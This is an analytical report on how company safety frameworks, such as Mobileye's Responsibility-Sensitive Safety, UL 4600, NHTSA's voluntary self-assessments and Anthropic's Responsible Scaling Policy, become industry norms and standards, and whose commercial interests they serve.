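# How single-firm safety frameworks become industry norms, and whose interests they encode

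## What is a company safety framework, and when has it become a norm?

A safety framework is a published document in which a company or other body says how it will judge and limit the risks of a product. Developers of self-driving cars and of advanced AI models have published many since 2017. Some frameworks define safe behaviour mathematically. Others describe a company's testing in general terms, or commit the company to stronger safeguards once a product reaches a given level of danger. Most began as voluntary, and parts of several have since become part of technical standards and legislation.

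The company that builds a new technology usually knows more than any regulator about how it fails, so its first attempt at safety rules may be the best available. The company also has to sell its product under those rules, and its competitors may find them easier or harder to meet.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, shows how a company with the expertise to propose a safety standard can also have a commercial interest in it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, three of its researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), argued that test mileage could never prove a self-driving car safe enough. Showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about thirty billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They proposed a mathematical model of safe driving instead, and wanted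 to see such a model "adopted by the industry and regulatory bodies". The first half of the paper sets out the safety requirements, and the second half describes a system design that meets them. The argument about mileage may well be correct, but a regulator trying to separate the engineering from the sales pitch would have needed expertise found mostly at companies like Mobileye.

### Norms, standards and rigor

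A norm is a practice that an industry expects its firms to follow, whether or not a law requires it. The political scientist Martha Finnemore uses a definition now common in her field: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Because the expectation has to be collective, nobody can create a norm by announcing one. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber espionage. The US government's condemnation of it did not change what other states thought proper, and a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Firms may dislike a norm and still conform to keep their standing.

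Finnemore also separates norms from principles. A principle states a goal and often leaves open who must do what, while a norm requires a particular actor to do a particular thing. "Safety comes first" is a principle, whereas "A developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities before release" could become a norm, because an outsider can name the developer that failed to do it. She observes that parties may prefer principles because vague wording allows some fudging. A framework can therefore spread through an industry as a text while the firms that copy it take on few new obligations. Better evidence of a norm than the number of copies is that a firm without the practice has to explain its absence to customers, officials or peers.

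A de facto standard is a practice that most firms follow although no official body has adopted it. A consensus standard is a document that a standards body has adopted by vote, and it stays voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The US government distinguishes the two by procedure. OMB's *Circular No. A-119* (1998), a White House budget office instruction to federal agencies, lists five attributes of a consensus body: openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and general agreement, which need not be unanimous. It groups "company standards" and "de facto standards" together as private standards that did not go through the full process. On this view, a company's rule can lack the standing of a consensus standard even if every firm in the market follows it, because nobody outside the company had a right to object to the draft.

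None of these labels measures how good a rule is. A rule is rigorous when its requirements are specific enough for a firm to fail them, someone other than the firm checks, and failure has a consequence. A strong norm can lack all three. For example, every firm in an industry may feel obliged to publish a safety report, even if no firm could fail the requirements for one.

Regulatory capture means steering rules toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss, who edited a 2014 volume on the subject, add that the industry must have intended the shift and acted to bring it about, a condition that much writing on capture leaves out. An industry can benefit from a rule without capture, whether by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule also serves the public. They also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces a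 regulation's public benefit but leaves some, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new one. Their definition concerns government regulation, but the question of capture also arises for private rules once firms have to follow them.

A lowest-common-denominator norm is set at the level that the least willing participant accepts, and it can arise without anyone plotting it. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), trace the idea to the political scientist Arild Underdal, who was writing about treaties. He reasoned that if an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and each party considers only its own payoff, the agreement will contain only what the least enthusiastic party can accept. Hovi and Sprinz argue that this law holds less often than people suppose, mainly because many bodies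 do not require unanimity. For example, European talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled in the late 1980s while every government had a veto, and an ambitious rule became possible after the European Community moved to majority voting. How strict an industry norm can be therefore depends a good deal on the voting rule of whichever body takes up a company's framework.

### From company document to law

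A framework can pass through six stages on its way from one company to a whole industry.

| Stage | Who settles the text | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Company document | The company alone | Criticism for breaking its own promise |
| Imitation by rivals | Each rival, for itself | Unflattering comparison with other firms |
| Joint industry paper | All the companies that sign | Its standing with the other signatories |
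| Consensus standard | A voting group of companies, users and others | Little directly, though customers and courts may ask why |
| Contract or insurance term | The buyer or the insurer | The sale, or the cover |
| Law | A legislature or regulator | Penalties, recalls or court orders |

Underdal's reasoning fits the joint paper best. Each company decides whether to sign, so a reluctant one can hold out for softer wording, at least if the others think they need its signature. A consensus standard is put to a vote instead, which removes that veto.

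Few frameworks go through all six stages, and the order can change. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a life cycle in which a norm emerges, spreads in a "cascade" and is then internalized. Law can enter such a cycle late or early. Finnemore points out that many professional norms in cybersecurity began as best practices and became law over time, while other laws try to create an expectation that people do not yet share, and sometimes fail, as with copyright and file sharing. She also describes something close to the contract stage, when firms adopted the voluntary cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, partly to build trust within their supply chains.

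US federal policy makes it easier for consensus standards to become law. The 2016 revision of OMB's *Circular No. A-119* tells agencies to use consensus standards rather than government-written ones in regulation and procurement, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must report its reasons. Agencies can adopt a private standard simply by citing it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. They keep considerable discretion, and the 1998 version expressly left them the authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Still, whoever shapes a consensus standard has an advantage in shaping the regulation.

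When no consensus standard would meet an agency's needs, OMB directs the agency to consider other standards that would and that are widely used in the market. Agencies should also weigh how prevalent a standard already is. A company that persuades enough of its rivals to copy its document can therefore improve the document's chances of government adoption before any standards body has voted on it.

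### How standards bodies vote

Two bodies that matter for self-driving cars, UL (a safety-testing and standards organisation) and IEEE (a professional association of engineers), develop standards under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers. ANSI (2025) requires that anyone with a direct and material interest be able to take part, object and appeal. For a safety standard, balance customarily means that no single interest category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats. ANSI's example of consensus is a vote in which most members take part and at least two-thirds of those voting approve.

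IEEE requires more. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual* of its standards association, IEEE SA, at least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and 75% of those voting for or against must approve. A vote against counts toward the approval figure only if the voter gives reasons. The working group that wrote the draft, or part of that group, then replies to each objection and must make a reasonable attempt to satisfy the objectors. It sends unresolved objections back to all the voters, who may change their votes. The draft can go forward with unresolved objections once 75% approve and the required rounds are over.

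If producers hold a full third of an IEEE balloting group and all vote no, with reasons, while everyone else votes yes, approval is 67% and the draft fails. Producers acting together can therefore block an IEEE standard, although they cannot pass one without help. The word "consensus" tends to hide this. The same split would pass under ANSI's example rule, which accepts exactly two-thirds approval.

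The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives votes to national standards bodies, not companies. It approves a text when two-thirds of the countries participating in the relevant committee vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Companies work on ISO standards through their national bodies and the experts who write the drafts.

How well the cap on each interest works depends on who classifies the voters. ANSI typically classifies members by the business of their employer or sponsor, whereas individuals in an IEEE ballot classify themselves by technical background, which may not match their employment. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies between bodies, sometimes dramatically. ANSI tests for dominance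 by one interest only if someone complains in writing. All of these votes concern an existing text, so capping seats does not undo the influence of a company that supplied the first draft and chose the concepts that voters argue about.

### US vehicle regulation

Standards for cars matter more because the US government does not approve each model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, which cover brakes, lamps, seat belts and other features, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's description of its compliance office, explains how the agency checks those certifications. Each year it buys some new vehicles from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure starts an investigation, in which the manufacturer may examine the vehicle and question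 the laboratory's staff. If the evidence confirms the failure, the agency presses for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses faces an initial decision of noncompliance, a public hearing and then a final decision.

Recalls happen after the product is on the road, and they can be slow. In 2015, NHTSA ordered the largest recall ever, covering more than 63 million Takata airbags. Years later, nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags were still in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*.

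Self-certification can still be rigorous. For an ordinary brake, the government wrote the test, an outside laboratory can repeat it, and a failure can lead to a recall. But the government has mostly not written the test for an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task at least under some conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) counts one final federal rule on automated vehicles, about protecting occupants in a crash, and ten more in preparation. NHTSA asked for comments on a general framework for ADS safety in 2020 and was still analysing them in July 2026. Most driverless taxis keep a steering wheel and pedals, so they comply with the existing standards, but none of those standards sets a pass mark for the software's driving. For more unusual designs, even the existing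 tests may not work. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a manufacturer can certify a vehicle without ensuring that the agency's own procedures could test it.

The agency can still require a recall when a technology poses an unreasonable safety risk, and since 2021 it has made companies report crashes that involve automated systems. States add rules on licensing and testing, though federal law limits how far they can set vehicle safety standards. But companies still largely decide how safely an ADS must drive before they put it on the road, and their frameworks are attempts to answer that question.

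### Four frameworks and their authors

Three of the four cases come from self-driving cars and one from AI. They differ in how much of the framework was a single firm's own work.

Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines when a car is driving safely and which party is to blame for a crash. It is a single-firm framework, since all three authors worked for the company. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left some of the model's numbers to be settled in discussion with regulators, and such a model can be lenient or strict depending on the numbers chosen.

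The Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) is a public safety report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has invited developers of automated driving systems (ADS) to produce since 2017. The government, rather than any one company, supplied the template, but each company decides what to disclose about itself. By July 2026, 35 companies had produced one, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the public could still read 26 of them.

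UL 4600 is a consensus standard that requires a developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Edge Case Research, a small firm that specialised in the safety of autonomous systems, drafted it with UL, and a committee then voted on the text. The firm didn't build cars, so its interest differed from a carmaker's: a standard that requires careful safety arguments creates work for people who know how to make them.

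Anthropic, an AI developer, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023. The RSP is a frontier safety framework, a policy under which a developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and adds safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic wrote the policy for itself and can amend it without anyone else's approval. Rival developers later published similar frameworks with their own thresholds.

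## Why do companies publish safety frameworks, and why do rivals copy them?

No law at the time required Anthropic to publish its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, or its rivals to respond with policies of their own. Writing a framework takes staff time, and critics can then hold the company to what it published. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have several explanations for why firms do it anyway, most of them developed from older subjects such as toxic emissions, employment law and the loss of two coal barges. A company may have several of these motives at once, but the explanations lead to different predictions, so the history of a particular framework can be evidence for or against each one.

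### Why firms come to resemble one another

Organisations in the same field tend to become alike, a process sociologists call isomorphism. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of this process. They described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as governments and funders, and doesn't require a legal order. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what works copy organisations that seem to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same idea of good practice between employers.

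*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes how WNET, a New York public television station, faced all three in the 1980s. The station depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, and it did not want to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, but consultants advised a more top-down structure, partly to make it look modern, and WNET ended up resembling every other broadcaster.

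AI developers work under similar pressures. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists several similar requests that followed, including a G7 code of conduct and commitments made at a summit in Seoul. Companies could legally refuse, but few want to disappoint a government that may soon regulate them. Companies also face uncertainty because there is no agreed method for showing that a new AI model or a driverless car is safe enough. Copying a respected rival's document at least gives a company something to tell its board. Safety researchers also take their methods with them when they change jobs.

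If isomorphism explains the copying, rivals should adopt a framework's structure and vocabulary before anyone has shown that it prevents harm, and their frameworks should resemble each other more than their products do. Firms waiting for results before adopting a framework would be evidence against the theory. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because engineers who face the same hazard may reach the same answer independently, but shared wording is stronger evidence.

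### Acting before the legislature does

Firms may also restrain themselves to prevent regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to press for regulation, which takes effort because they must inform themselves and organise. If the firms have already done enough, consumers don't campaign, because what they could still gain isn't worth the effort.

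Suppose a campaign for a stricter rule would cost the public 10 and win a rule worth 30, for a net gain of 20. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns. If the firms volunteer measures worth 21, a campaign could add only 9 and would still cost 10, so the public doesn't campaign. The firms avoid the stricter rule, and the public gains 21 instead of 20. The firms deter their opponents by making them better off, whereas in ordinary models of deterrence a company keeps a competitor out by making entry less rewarding.

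Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that a rising threat led firms to cut their releases. This measure is indirect, because growing membership may also mean that customers and employees care more about pollution, and they could reward a cleaner firm even if no new law were likely. Firms may also cut pollution to save money, since it can be a symptom of inefficient production, as Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. A safety framework could also save money by preventing expensive accidents.

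The good outcome in the model depends on the public knowing what it has received. If people believe a measure is worth 21 when it is worth 5, firms have avoided a rule worth 30 by providing only 5. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. de Bettignies and Robinson, two business-school economists, have a more pessimistic model in which firms sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from looking like good citizens under them. In that model, corporate responsibility can leave society better or worse off, depending on how much political influence costs.

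The effect that Malhotra and colleagues measured was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A leading firm therefore has a reason to want rivals to copy its framework, since a single holdout may revive interest in a law. The US chemical industry's trade association, for example, made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. Because every company is needed, a holdout also has the same bargaining power as a reluctant signatory to a joint industry paper.

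Timing is the best evidence on whether companies publish safety frameworks to forestall legislation. Companies with that motive would publish or tighten their frameworks when a bill looked likely to pass, and lose interest when it no longer did. If a company tightened its framework after legislation had become less likely, preemption would be a weak explanation.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money, provided that the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs does not require an initial loss. A rival with higher costs quickly cuts its output, so the firm can raise its price or take market share at once, even if the rival stays in business.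 The strategy can also be hard to reverse, which makes the threat more credible. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it, and an old antitrust dispute in which an industry-wide wage contract fell hardest on small, labour-intensive firms and spared larger ones that relied on machinery.

Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small rivals, which take the price as given. The dominant firm profits if the rule raises the price it can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises its own average cost. With demand otherwise unchanged, this comes to:

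ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in its rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is σ, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side is one half. The rule is then profitable for the dominant firm if it raises that firm's average cost by less than half as much as it raises the rivals' marginal cost. The right-hand side shrinks as σ approaches 1, because a firm with nearly the whole market has few rivals to burden. Where new firms cannot easily enter, even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's profits, if buyers will pay the higher price.

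Safety frameworks mostly impose fixed costs. A safety team, a set of test procedures and an outside audit cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. These costs don't raise the cost of producing one more unit, so they don't push up the price directly. They affect competition by making small firms unprofitable. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average cost can drive some rivals out and keep others from entering. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* extends to fixed costs a theory that had concentrated on variable costs.

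*Illustration: a rule that costs every firm it covers $20 million a year*

| Firm's annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| $500 million | 4% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| $100 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |

The rule would barely affect the largest firm, but it would cost a small firm 20% of its revenue, which is more than many small firms earn in profit. Large firms can therefore afford rules that require staff and paperwork. Small firms do better under rules that exempt them or whose cost grows with sales.

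Large firms won't necessarily lobby for the rule, since they pay the $20 million too. If the $10 billion firm keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million of sales to break even. That equals all of the small firm's sales, so driving out one small competitor would at best cover the expense. The rule becomes attractive when there are dozens of small competitors to drive out, when one of them might grow into a serious rival, or when weaker competition would let the large firm raise its prices by a little more than 0.2% without losing customers.

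A size threshold removes most of this advantage by exempting the firms the rule would have hurt most, though a company just above the line still has twenty times the giant's burden relative to revenue. The threshold may also exempt a small company with a dangerous product. Customers and insurers don't have to follow a statutory threshold, and may demand the same paperwork from a supplier of any size.

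The cost of complying with a framework depends on a company's existing design as well as its size. A company whose design already meets its own framework, as Mobileye's did, has little more to spend, while an equally large rival with a different design may have to start again.

Under this theory, a company that publishes a framework should want it to become mandatory and should favour requirements that have high fixed costs or closely fit its own design. It should also resist exemptions for small competitors, since a generous threshold would spare them the costs that give it an advantage. A framework that stays truly voluntary raises nobody else's costs, so the theory does little to explain why a company would publish one unless it expects a mandate or a demand from customers to follow.

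### Law that absorbs company practice

A framework can shape the law without any lobbying. American civil rights statutes forbade discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded, with help from lawyers and personnel professionals, by creating grievance procedures and antiharassment policies. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) describes how courts came to recognise these procedures, which resembled those of public law, as a sign of compliance. This recognition brought legal and market benefits to the employers that had them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

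Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more deferential to employers' organizational structures over time, and eventually inferred from a structure's mere presence that the employer had not discriminated. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something they could not observe. These opinions cannot establish how many of the employers had discriminated. According to the review essay *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* takes the harsher view that many such practices appear to prohibit discrimination but change little in practice.

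It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a company takes safety seriously. An official who has to decide whether a developer took "reasonable" care will look for something to inspect, and the company's framework is readily available. Edelman's work suggests that officials will increasingly check whether a framework exists and whether the company followed it, and put less effort into measuring the danger itself. A regulator that set its own safety standard and failed companies whose paperwork was in order would be evidence against this. The process can happen without anyone intending it, unlike regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

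### Is following custom a defence?

Courts have a much older doctrine for deciding how much weight to give an industry's customs. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had put in at the Delaware Breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the morning report or its equivalent. The two tugs had only their masters' private radio sets, which were not working. The trial judge held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked proper radios, and the owner appealed.

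Judge Learned Hand upheld the decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that common practice is never the measure of it, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must decide for themselves what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and obviously useful. Hand found that only one line of tugs routinely supplied them, but thought this was enough to say that the owners who had them were right "and the others too slack".

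It is unclear whether tug owners customarily supplied radios. Witnesses at the trial called radio use on tugs "almost . . . a universal practice", according to *The T.J. Hooper*, a case summary by Quimbee, a legal study service. But they may have been counting sets that masters bought for themselves, while Hand was asking what owners supplied. If the witnesses were right, the owner had fallen below custom, and Hand did not need to decide whether custom could excuse the owner.

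Under the ruling, once a leading company has adopted a cheap and effective precaution in its framework, competitors that omit it can no longer safely excuse themselves by saying that nobody takes it. Several legal scholars have applied this reasoning to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts rely heavily on industry standards and practice to set the duty of care, and that a developer who falls short of published standards may be in breach even when its competitors do no better. By contrast, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could cite compliance with an accepted standard as a defence against a charge of recklessness. Under Hand's rule, such compliance would help in a negligence case but would not settle it.

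A written framework also exposes the company that writes it to legal risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have used manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards the manufacturers knew about. It relies on *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that a developer who has safety logs must act on them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to copy the leader's framework and keep the promises vague.

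If liability drives the copying, we would expect plaintiffs to cite the leader's framework against companies that lack an equivalent, and those companies to adopt its most concrete precautions first. Judges would remove that incentive if they excused a missing precaution because the rest of the industry lacked it too. Hand's independence and the deference that Edelman found can be partly reconciled, because some precautions are easier for judges to assess than others. A judge can tell whether a tug has a radio and what a radio costs. The adequacy of a developer's internal testing is harder to observe, and so closer to the matters on which the judges in Edelman's sample deferred.

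### Race to the top or race to the bottom

Companies that publish frameworks often hope to start a "race to the top". In such a race, one firm adopts a stricter practice than its rivals and benefits because customers, recruits or officials prefer a careful company. Rivals copy the practice to catch up, which removes the leader's advantage and gives it a reason to go further. Anthropic has defended its own policy along these lines.

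For competition to make AI companies safer, people whose choices affect a company must care about safety and be able to tell a careful firm from a careless one. The reward for a precaution must also exceed its cost, and rivals must copy the practice itself, because copying only the wording improves their documents but not their safety. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), which warns against assuming that governments would do better than companies, argues that self-regulation sometimes works when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public expects. Users notice when a chatbot is abusive, but they can't tell how thoroughly its developer tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

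The same competition can start a "race to the bottom." Safety work costs money and delays products. If buyers cannot see the difference, or if the harm would fall on other people, a company that does less safety work can sell sooner or more cheaply, and careful companies must follow it or lose business. This happens only if the expense or delay is large enough to affect who wins. A $20 million expense would not start such a race among $10 billion companies, though a six-month product delay might. The race also requires that no minimum standard be set by law, liability or insurers.

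*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this second explanation to AI developers. They define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. When one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to do the same, though the incentive alone doesn't show that they do.

Outside verification could make more of a company's safety work visible to the people who might reward it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated tools for governing AI models in use under four political scenarios, and industry self-regulation came out weakest. It received the only three "Blocks" ratings, all for tools in which a provider attests to something about its own system. Such attestations mean little unless a trusted third party verifies them, and the scenario assumed that no independent certifier existed. Self-regulation had an advantage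 with only one tool, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Where outsiders can check only some precautions, companies may compete to improve those while cutting back on the rest.

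## How did Mobileye's driving-safety model become an IEEE standard?

Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. IEEE 2846 followed five years later, and its drafters had used RSS as their starting point. In between, Intel promoted the model, eleven companies included it in a joint paper, a Chinese industry body wrote a standard based on it, and Nvidia released a rival that Mobileye called a copy. The IEEE standard keeps the idea that a self-driving car must make assumptions about what other road users will do, but leaves out RSS's formula, numbers and rule for assigning blame.

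### The case against counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human driving kills someone about once in a million hours. They reached their figure of thirty billion test miles by assuming that society would accept self-driving cars only if they were a thousand times safer.

Even a very long test can mislead. A car that kills once per hundred million hours is ten times too dangerous by this measure, but it has about a 37% chance of killing nobody in a hundred million hours of testing. In that case, the tester could not tell it from a perfect car. Simulation does not easily solve this problem, because other drivers react to what the car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that a simulator realistic enough to reproduce those reactions would be harder to validate than the car.

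Some people who had doubts about the rest of the paper accepted this part. In *Experts Weigh in on Mobileye's AV Safety Model*, an EE Times article, Yoshida (2017) quotes Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who later helped write UL 4600, agreeing that brute-force testing would not make the cars safe enough for full-scale use. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) called the argument a straw man, since nobody had proposed a billion hours of driving before a car could go on sale. The result also depends heavily on the thousandfold target. By the same arithmetic, a company that only had to show that its cars matched human drivers would need tens of millions of test miles, not tens of billions.

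Other objections to mileage apply whatever the target. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer and Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards, raised one in *Developer perspective*, a talk at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Weast, 2019). He pointed out that a mile driven in an easy place is worth less than a mile driven in a hard one. Counting disengagements, when a human has to take over, is no better, because it rewards companies for avoiding difficult roads.

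Mobileye also had a commercial reason to dislike the contest. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive and one of the paper's three authors, warned in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) that without an agreed model, companies would boast about their sensors and test miles and build over-engineered cars that were too expensive. Mobileye built its systems mainly around cameras, and the paper itself criticised competitors' reliance on heavy computing, costly maps and exotic sensors.

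### Five rules and a following distance

RSS puts five rules of ordinary good driving into mathematical form:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

In the model, two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each car must then make a "proper response", which usually means braking or no longer moving sideways toward the other. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an academic introduction to the model, describes it more as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than as a method of driving.

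The first rule needs a minimum gap between a car and the one ahead of it:

d_min = [vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)]₊

Here d_min is the smallest safe gap, v is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which, in the worst case, it is still accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car may brake as hard as b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its stopping distance from there. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. The small plus sign means that a negative answer counts as zero.

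Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², the formula gives 15 + 0.4 + 124 − 56.25, or about 83 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 82.7 and the gap shrinks to about 42 m. The two-second rule that human drivers learn would give 60 m.

*Safe gap at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 3 m/s²*

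| Braking of the rear car | Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 64 m | 83 m | 94 m |
| 6 m/s² | 23 m | 42 m | 53 m |

These choices also determine how much traffic a road can carry. If cars are 5 m long and all keep exactly the minimum gap, one lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with an 83 m gap and about 2,300 with a 42 m gap. Whoever sets the parameters therefore decides how much safety to trade for traffic flow. The first version of the paper assumed that both cars could brake equally hard, which at 8 m/s² gives a gap of only about 21 m. Mobileye tells governments that they can tune the model to local roads and driving habits. A country that puts safety first, for example, might require longer gaps.

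A higher b_min shortens the gap, but the car must then be able to brake that hard on the road it is on, and it will surprise the driver behind more often.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following the rule never runs into the car ahead, provided it starts at a safe distance and the assumptions hold. At each moment the car may do only what would leave a safe gap even if the car in front braked as hard as possible. If the following car has no such option, it brakes. Its software has to check only the next moment instead of every possible future. They also prove that no two cars on a multi-lane road would collide if every car made the proper response.

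### A car that is never to blame

A car surrounded by highway traffic cannot stop its neighbour from swerving into it, so no car can be safe regardless of what others do. RSS is therefore designed to ensure only that a car never causes an accident for which it is to blame, and it defines blame in advance. In the 2017 version, if one car follows another and the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car is to blame for the crash. If a car cuts in too close, both cars are to blame, unless one of them was keeping near the centre of its lane and was not moving sideways faster than the other.

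The model's rules for pedestrians changed between versions. At first the car was to blame for hitting a pedestrian unless the car had stopped, the pedestrian was running implausibly fast, or the pedestrian hit the side of a car that was hardly moving sideways. A later version gives priority by type of road, and on a residential street the pedestrian has it. But if someone steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible, and it can approach the crossing at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Most people drive through green lights this way, though many would slow down for a child at the kerb.

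This definition would mainly protect manufacturers, and Mobileye was open about that. Shashua said in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that "the suppliers of the technology and the [auto] manufacturers" are liable, so the industry needed a model that clarified blame. Fixing the rules of fault in advance could make investigations short and conclusive, according to The Times of Israel's *Mobileye’s CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*. Intel, which had bought Mobileye in 2017, publicised Shashua's call for standards that would "definitively assign accident fault". Clear rules could also help victims, because a company whose car had followed too closely would find it hard to deny fault, particularly if the car had recorded the gap.

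Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, and Koopman both welcomed the paper as a first step when Yoshida interviewed them. Koopman said equating "safe" with "not my fault" was a reasonable starting point but had pitfalls. A self-driving car that brakes harder than it needs to could lead to rear-end crashes, and under the model the human driver behind would be at fault. Human drivers also cannot see the car's safety margin, so they may violate it without knowing. Koopman argued that if a company's cars were in a huge number of crashes, blaming humans every time would not make the design good. The Register went further, worrying that the number of crashes would not matter at all as long as the car did not "cause" them by the company's own definition.

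Koopman also expected machine learning to find loopholes. He described a human driver who cuts into a gap that is too short and then brakes to create a proper following distance, which puts the cars behind at risk. A self-driving car might learn a similar manoeuvre that never breaks its own rules.

Cummings objected to the word "proof", saying that what computer scientists call provably safe is not what test engineers mean by safe. The guarantee covers the car's planning (its choice of what to do next) and assumes that the car has sensed its surroundings correctly. Mobileye acknowledged that a hardware failure, a software bug or a sensing mistake could still cause blameworthy accidents, and aimed to keep such accidents to one in a billion hours. Cummings doubted the figure for software, given the industry's history of recalls.

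For sensing, the paper relied on combining separate systems, arguing that this would cut the data needed for validation to about 100,000 hours. If two systems fail independently, each in about one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Koopman doubted that lidar and radar would fail as independently as this requires.

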